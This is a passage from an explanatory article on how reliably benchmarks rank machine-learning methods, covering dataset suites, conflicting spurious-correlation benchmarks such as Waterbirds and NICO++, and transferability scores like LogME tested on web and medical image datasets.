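One remedy is to replace the single benchmark with a suite of varied datasets. *STRABLE*, which is about data tables and not images, gives a formula for how quickly the average ranking settles. Suppose method A beats method B by Δ points on average, and the difference varies between datasets with a standard deviation of ν. The chance that A has the higher average on a suite of N datasets is

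Φ(√N × Δ/ν)

If Δ is one point and ν is three points, a single dataset puts A ahead 63% of the time, six datasets 79%, and 27 datasets 96%. The estimates for the full ranking on real tables follow a similar course:

| Datasets in the suite | Kendall's τ with the ranking over all similar tables | Pairs misordered |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.86 | 7% |
| 54 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 108 | 0.93 | 3.5% |

These figures depend on a fitted curve. The last one is an extrapolation, and its plausible range is 0.90 to 0.95. Image methods could need more or fewer datasets.

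Finding the best method usually takes fewer datasets than ranking every method correctly, because near-ties between middling methods don't affect the choice. The runner-up isn't always the hardest method to rule out. A method that trails the leader by four times as much as the runner-up does can be harder to separate from the leader if its gap varies five times as much across datasets.

The formula also shows that suites are of limited use to a single user. In the example, A is better than B on average, and a large enough suite will almost certainly show this. But A has only a 63% chance of being better on any one new dataset, however large the suite was. To improve on those odds, the user has to know which datasets in the suite resemble the target.

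On real tables, it mattered a great deal how closely the benchmark resembled the data at hand. STRABLE compared the rankings of methods on the third of tables with the most words per cell and the third with the fewest. τ between the two rankings was only 0.09, so about 45% of pairs changed order. Large language models were useful for tables with long texts and rarely worth their cost elsewhere. The overall ranking is stable partly because most of the tables contain short strings, and it would be a poor guide for someone with a table full of product reviews. An average over skin lesions, satellite tiles and camera traps could hide similar differences.

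### Benchmarks built for the same purpose

Datasets that seem to serve the same purpose can still rank methods differently. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, studied benchmarks for methods that stop a network from relying on misleading cues. In Waterbirds, for example, most of the water birds appear in front of water, so a network can do well on average by using the background but fail on a water bird photographed on land. The score is the network's accuracy on the group of images where it does worst.

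In published results for 22 methods, scores on Waterbirds correlated negatively with scores on NICO++, another benchmark for the same purpose. DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was second worst on NICO++. The methods' scores had a standard deviation of about six points on each benchmark, so saturation doesn't explain the disagreement. Some of it may be noise, because LISA rather than DFR came first on Waterbirds in Bell and colleagues' own evaluation of the methods.

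They propose three tests for such a benchmark. Ordinary training should do clearly worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar kind of difficulty should rank methods similarly. For the third test they measure how much the misleading cue matters with

K = log(likelihood of the worst group's labels under a reweighted model / likelihood under an ordinary model)

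Training the reweighted model gives more weight to images from small groups, which makes it less likely to use the cue. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so misleading cues make Waterbirds harder but don't seem to be the main difficulty in NICO++. The two rankings differ at least partly because the benchmarks measure different things.

Bell and colleagues suggest that users calculate K for their own data and take the winner from the benchmark with the closest value. On eight datasets, this did better than taking the method with the best average over all benchmarks in six cases. The size of the differences is less encouraging:

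| Rule for choosing the method | Average worst-group accuracy over the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Best average over all benchmarks | 71.5% |
| Best average over the benchmarks that passed the tests | 72.3% |
| Winner on the closest benchmark | 71.8% |

The closest-benchmark rule comes second because of a poor choice on one dataset, MetaShift, where it scored 7.7 points below the average over valid benchmarks. Without MetaShift, it would have come first. Eight datasets are too few to show that this measure of similarity works, though matching a benchmark to the target is sensible.

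### Scores that predict transfer without full training

Transferability scores estimate how well a pretrained model will do after fine-tuning. They take less compute than fine-tuning because they only require running the target images through the model once and examining the outputs. H-score is high when the features differ a lot between classes and contain little redundant information. LogME estimates how well a Bayesian linear model could explain the target labels from the features. If such scores were accurate, a team could compare dozens of models without fine-tuning any of them.

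Researchers have mostly tested these scores on web datasets, including CIFAR-10, and those tests make the scores look better than they are. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, examined the usual test, in which a score ranks 11 networks, most of them ResNets and DenseNets of different sizes. They ranked the networks in one fixed order, based mainly on size, and used it for every dataset without looking at any images. Its weighted τ with the true ranking averaged 0.91 over six datasets, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the transferability scores.

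They built the fixed order to exploit a known pattern in the test, so it isn't a serious selection rule, but it shows that a score can do well just by picking out large networks. When Singh and colleagues removed the larger versions and left one network from each family, every score fell below 0.6 on most of the datasets. The size of a score difference was also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On the pet photographs, a gap of 0.09 in LogME could correspond to an accuracy difference of either half a point or two and a half points.

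Claßen and colleagues tested seven transferability scores on eight medical datasets in August 2026. The candidates for each target dataset were 12 ResNet-18 networks, one pretrained on ImageNet and 11 on other medical datasets. They calculated the scores on random samples of the target's training images, drawing each sample five times.

The rankings were often unstable. With 5% of the breast ultrasound images (about 27), LogME ranked the network pretrained on blood cells first in four samples and last in the fifth. LEEP, another of the scores, ranked the same network last every time. Rankings became steadier with more images, but even with the full training sets they agreed poorly with fine-tuning results.

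The researchers attribute the poor agreement to the medical images, but their candidates all had the same architecture, and Singh's results suggest that the scores also work poorly on web images when the networks are similar in size. The fine-tuning results were also unstable. The blood-cell network ranked third, sixth or tenth depending on the sample of ultrasound images, so no score could have predicted its rank consistently.

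How much these errors matter depends on regret, the performance lost by not choosing the best candidate. When blood cells were the target, every candidate reached an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.997, so even a completely wrong ranking would have lost almost no performance. The choice mattered more on other targets. A team that always chose the ImageNet network would have had the most accurate model on four of the eight datasets, but would have lost between 2.4 and 8.7 points of accuracy on the other four (three sets of CT scans and one of retinal scans).
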